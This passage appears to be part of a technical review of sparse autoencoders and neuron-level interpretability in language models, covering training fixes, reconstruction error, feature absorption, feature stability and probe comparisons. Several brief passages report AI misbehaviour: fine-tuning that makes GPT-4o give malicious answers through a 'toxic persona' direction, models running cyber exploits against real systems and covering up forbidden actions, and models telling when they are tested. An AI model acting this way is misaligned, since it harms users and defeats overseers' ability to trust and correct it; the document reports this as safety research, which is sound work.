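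Gao and colleagues at OpenAI combined two similar ideas. They initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, so each latent at first responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction and tends to fire where it can improve the result. They also added an auxiliary loss, a simpler relative of ghost grads, which trains a set of dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. The set is typically the 512 dead latents with the highest encoder values on the current token. This loss adds only about 10% to the compute required. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. With both, 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

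### Reconstruction error

Fewer dead latents and less shrinkage both improve the reconstruction, but the usual score, loss recovered, makes it hard to tell how good the reconstruction is. It compares the SAE with a baseline in which the activations are set to zero. This inflates the score even more for the residual stream than for one MLP layer, because zeroing the stream erases nearly everything the model has computed so far. If zeroing the stream raises a model's loss from 2 to 12, an SAE that raises it to 3 scores 90%, though a rise from 2 to 3 would make a good language model much worse.

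Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper, suspected that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on such a scale. He and Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, preferred to measure how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model that predicts as well as the one with the SAE inserted. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs would score between 1% and 10% on the compute measure, or worse.

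The compute measure is hard to use because it requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, which outside researchers often don't have. Members of the DeepMind team pointed out that loss recovered is adequate for comparing two SAEs at the same place in the same model, which was all they had used it for. Their rankings therefore stand, but the compute measure undermines the impression that an SAE with 98% loss recovered has captured nearly everything in the model.

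The errors also change the model's output more than their size suggests. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with reconstructions from Bloom's SAEs, and compared the effect with that of random vectors equally far from the true activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Shortening the true activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so the harm came from the reconstruction's direction rather than from shrinkage.

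Gurnee noted that the random baseline might be too weak a comparison. If many directions in the model's activation space don't affect its output, much of a random error does no damage. Anthropic made the same point that April about its own experiments with random perturbations. So the comparison shows that SAE errors fall on directions the model uses, but it doesn't establish that they are unusually harmful compared with other errors in those directions.

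*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. This casts doubt on the hope that wider SAEs will eventually capture the rest. OpenAI's scaling curves point to the same problem, since they fit the data much better when they include some error that remains however large the SAE gets. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure that SAEs cannot represent.

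*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) adjusts the language model to suit the SAE instead of changing the SAE. The drawback is that the SAE describes a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to understand.

### From repairs to shared infrastructure

OpenAI's June 2024 paper came with training code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and a website for browsing latents from GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. OpenAI trained the GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five sixths of the way through the model, and had to split it into 512 parts to run it. Some of its latents fired on one concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But Gao and colleagues reported that many latents, especially in GPT-4, were still not monosemantic enough when judged on random activations instead of the strongest ones. Outsiders could look at the GPT-4 latents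 but could not experiment with them, because GPT-4's weights are private.

Google DeepMind did more for outside researchers by publishing SAEs for models that anyone can download. In August 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3.

By January 2025, Anthropic had also adopted DeepMind's design, training SAEs with JumpReLU and a method based on DeepMind's for estimating the threshold's slope. Unlike DeepMind, it let the estimate adjust all the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds. It replaced the L0 penalty with a tanh penalty, the kind it had abandoned a year earlier. It also added a small penalty on latents that did not fire, which pushed them back towards activity, and found this extremely helpful against dead latents. Little of the 2023 training method remained, but the SAEs still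 rebuilt activations from a few directions in a large dictionary.

### Feature absorption

Some faults come from that basic plan, so the new designs inherited them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a task with known answers, identifying whether a token begins with a given letter. They found latents that seemed to track a letter but failed to fire on some words that began with it. On those words, a more specific latent fired and also carried the information about the letter. They called this problem "feature absorption".

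Training would favour absorption because it reduces the number of active latents needed for an accurate reconstruction. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Both are present on the word "snake", so an SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs two active latents. But the SAE can tilt the "snake" latent's direction to include "starts with S" and turn the general latent off for that word. The reconstruction is just as accurate with one fewer active latent. An L1 penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, and an L0 penalty falls from 2λ to λ. With TopK, the SAE can activate another latent instead. Replacing L1 with a more exact way of limiting active latents therefore does not remove the incentive.

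The team had found absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU. In a follow-up with artificial features, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, they confirmed that it appears when features occur together. Absorption can also be partial, with the general latent firing weakly where it should fire strongly. It can mislead researchers because a latent can look perfectly monosemantic in every example where it fires and still miss cases that its label should cover. For instance, someone using a "deception" latent to detect deception could not conclude that the model was not representing deception just because the latent did not fire.

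The reconstruction term causes a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that if an SAE has fewer latents than there are features to find, and some of those features are correlated, it mixes parts of the correlated features in one latent. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all train on reconstruction error, so none of them removes the cause.

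## Doubts about whether the features are real and useful

Absorption and hedging are reasons to expect that some latents won't match anything the model itself represents. From 2025 on, some researchers tested more directly whether latents matched the model's representations, and others asked whether latents were useful even if they didn't. In late 2026, some researchers returned to studying neurons and questioned whether it had ever been necessary to replace them with latents.

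### Are latents the model's own units?

If a language model has a fixed set of features and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, only 30% of the latents appeared under both seeds. They saw the same instability in three language models. TopK SAEs were less consistent than the older ReLU design even at the same sparsity, so a change that improved reconstruction seems to have made the latents depend more on the seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, and that researchers should not treat it as a list of the features the model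 truly uses.

Paulo and Belrose's result seems to conflict with that of Bricken and colleagues, who had found fairly close matches between the latents of two separately trained transformers, but the earlier test was easier to pass. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent to the closest one in a dictionary of 4,096, judged by when the two fired. Paulo and Belrose paired latents one to one by direction, in dictionaries 32 times as large.

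The latents also depend on the size of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), researchers moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some closely resembled latents already there and had to replace them, while others added information that the smaller SAE had missed. A small SAE is therefore incomplete. The latents of a large SAE aren't basic units, because they can be broken down further. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

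A latent can also be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In several settings, these latents and those from trained models got similar scores on the usual automated test. Bricken and colleagues had met this problem in a one-layer model with shuffled weights, though human raters still favoured the features from the real model. Heap's team found it in much deeper models, which can have millions of latents, too many to rate by hand. Some of the latents' apparent meaning comes from the text, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activation, which an SAE can pick out.

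Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. They trained baseline SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the decoder or the encoder directions frozen at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the usual tests detect learned features, an ordinary SAE should easily beat all of these baselines. But the baselines scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about something without disturbing others.

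These baselines are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 that can point in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen version, which allows this movement, was the one that matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability. Even the fully frozen versions train the other half of the network. The result is stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues mostly present it that way.

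Their experiment on artificial data is a more direct test of the SAEs. They built activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The setting is harsh, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 80 to 320 active latents they allowed in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

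Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of features could exist even though SAEs disagree. They suppose that the model's representation of an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where each $a_i$ is a direction, $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, and at most $K$ of the $M$ features are active on any input. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, and the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, they prove that this description is very hard to replace. No other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ on some input.

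Real SAEs have too few latents and reconstruct imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues also ask what an undersized dictionary should learn. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so they need as many words as if they had separate ones for tree and sidewalk. Under their assumptions, an SAE with suitable sparsity should therefore recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as it grows.

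They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their latents, while the overlap for PCA was mostly 0% and at most 15%. Some broad latents that had split in a mid-sized SAE reappeared in a larger one, so the splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw may partly reverse as SAEs get larger.

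This is good evidence that SAEs are more stable than the 30% figure suggests, at least for common features. But Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. The result may not hold for the token-by-token activations of a model that writes text. Stability also doesn't rule out Heap's objection, because different SAEs could learn the same structure from the text.

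### Do latents help with practical tasks?

A latent might be useful whether or not it is one of the model's own units. The obvious competitor is a linear probe. A researcher labels texts according to whether a concept is present, then fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ to the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$:

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

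An SAE probe is trained on a small selection of latents instead of the raw activations. If latents really represent clean concepts, this should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable, because the probe has fewer irrelevant patterns to fit.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They created four difficult conditions: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus SAE probes. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them didn't consistently improve the results.

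The team also found that simple baselines did about as well as SAEs in uses that had first looked promising, such as spotting mislabelled data. The apparent advantage of SAE probes that combined latents from many tokens shrank once ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Two of the people on this study, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped develop Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, so hostility or inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

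Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training set, and one on about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on those prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost useful information. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

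Sceptics have found similar evidence in attempts to control a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. Directions computed from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. In the studies above, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and had examples of it. A probe is hard to beat in that situation, but it cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label.

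OpenAI used an SAE to study "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran the SAE on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found the latents whose activity rose most. They then added or subtracted these latents' directions to see which affected the behaviour. The most influential latent responded, in ordinary text, to the words of morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them.

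The SAE gave the researchers a readable explanation they could test: the training had strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. Simpler methods might also have found a direction that controls the behaviour, but without text examples showing what else the direction responds to. The case supports using SAEs to generate hypotheses and is consistent with the poor results on detection.

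Building more useful SAEs also requires tests that can recognise them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the measures in SAEBench and found that two should not be used. One, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing a few latents disrupts the detection of one concept while sparing related ones. The other, spurious correlation removal, tests whether removing latents can eliminate a bias in a classifier. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE appeared better than a trained one.

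The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four closely related variants of one SAE design from three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. Many claimed improvements in SAE design rest on differences about as small as those between these variants. The most reliable of the six measures was based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' sceptical study.

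Chanin estimated that, on one Gemma Scope SAE, two single scores for automated interpretability had to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. If Korznikov's scores were similarly noisy, the gap of 0.03 between the random baselines and trained SAEs is real, though small.

Both large interpretability teams behind this work have since changed priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those where it had a comparative advantage, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 can tell that it is being tested.

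Anthropic's team also changed its aims a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Their written reasoning was also becoming a poorer guide to what they were doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning. These arguments concern what safety work needs now, and neither team's change of aims is a finding that SAEs fail. DeepMind's explicit judgement on SAEs came earlier, from its detection experiments.

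### Were the neurons so bad?

The SAE programme started from the observation that neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier helped find the image-model circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. He had also started an OpenAI project that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

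Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, based on preliminary audits. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since both can be meaningful in such models. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its jobs were unrelated.

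The 90% figure depends on choices about what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the figure a rough indication that readers should not rely on too heavily.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the Goodfire team set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic,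 but find that a neuron's important firings usually have only a few functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows study, examined what neurons contribute to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

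The 1% figure describes what a neuron writes on a single occasion, so it is compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs. It also doesn't imply that each fact depends on a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. An interpretable neuron can still be a small part of a pattern spread over many neurons. Nanda's replication, which started from features rather than neurons, had found roughly the same thing.

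Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs fall short of similar classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using neurons doesn't require training a second network.

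The main challenge to the Goodfire results came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary ("dense") models, though in one family it rose by a factor of only 1.4.

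Goodfire reported that the model kept 7.8% of its active neurons, but its test left alone one "shared" expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the figure rose to about 18%, which is less striking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens.

These results don't refute the claim that individual neurons are legible, since the test did not examine what any neuron means. They do suggest that a full explanation of even one prediction would be very long. testingthewaters (2026) raises a different concern in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalling that researchers took up this work partly to predict how models will behave in situations nobody has seen. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on familiar text may be little help with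 that.

Cammarata contrasts his results with the poor ratings that neurons received in 2023. Both findings could be right, because the two models are so different. Anthropic's transformer had 512 neurons to cover everything in its training text, while Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a lone neuron does best by responding to two contexts, which shows why a shortage of neurons would favour ones that respond to more than one thing. Anthropic's model also had only one layer, so it had no earlier MLP to combine simple patterns into a specific concept before a neuron responded to it.

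The methods differ too. Jermyn scored examples from across the range of activation strengths, whereas the Goodfire researchers give most weight to strong activations, where they find neurons have most of their effect. They also trace each neuron's effects on later layers and use agents that can run experiments on the neurons.

Cammarata would go further and deny that a shortage of neurons produces arbitrary mixtures. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car instead of one, without combining unrelated things. His account is hard to apply to the neuron in Anthropic's model that responded to both HTTP requests and Korean text, unless those inputs share a function that the 2023 team missed. Running the newer methods on that small transformer could test this with fairly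 little compute.
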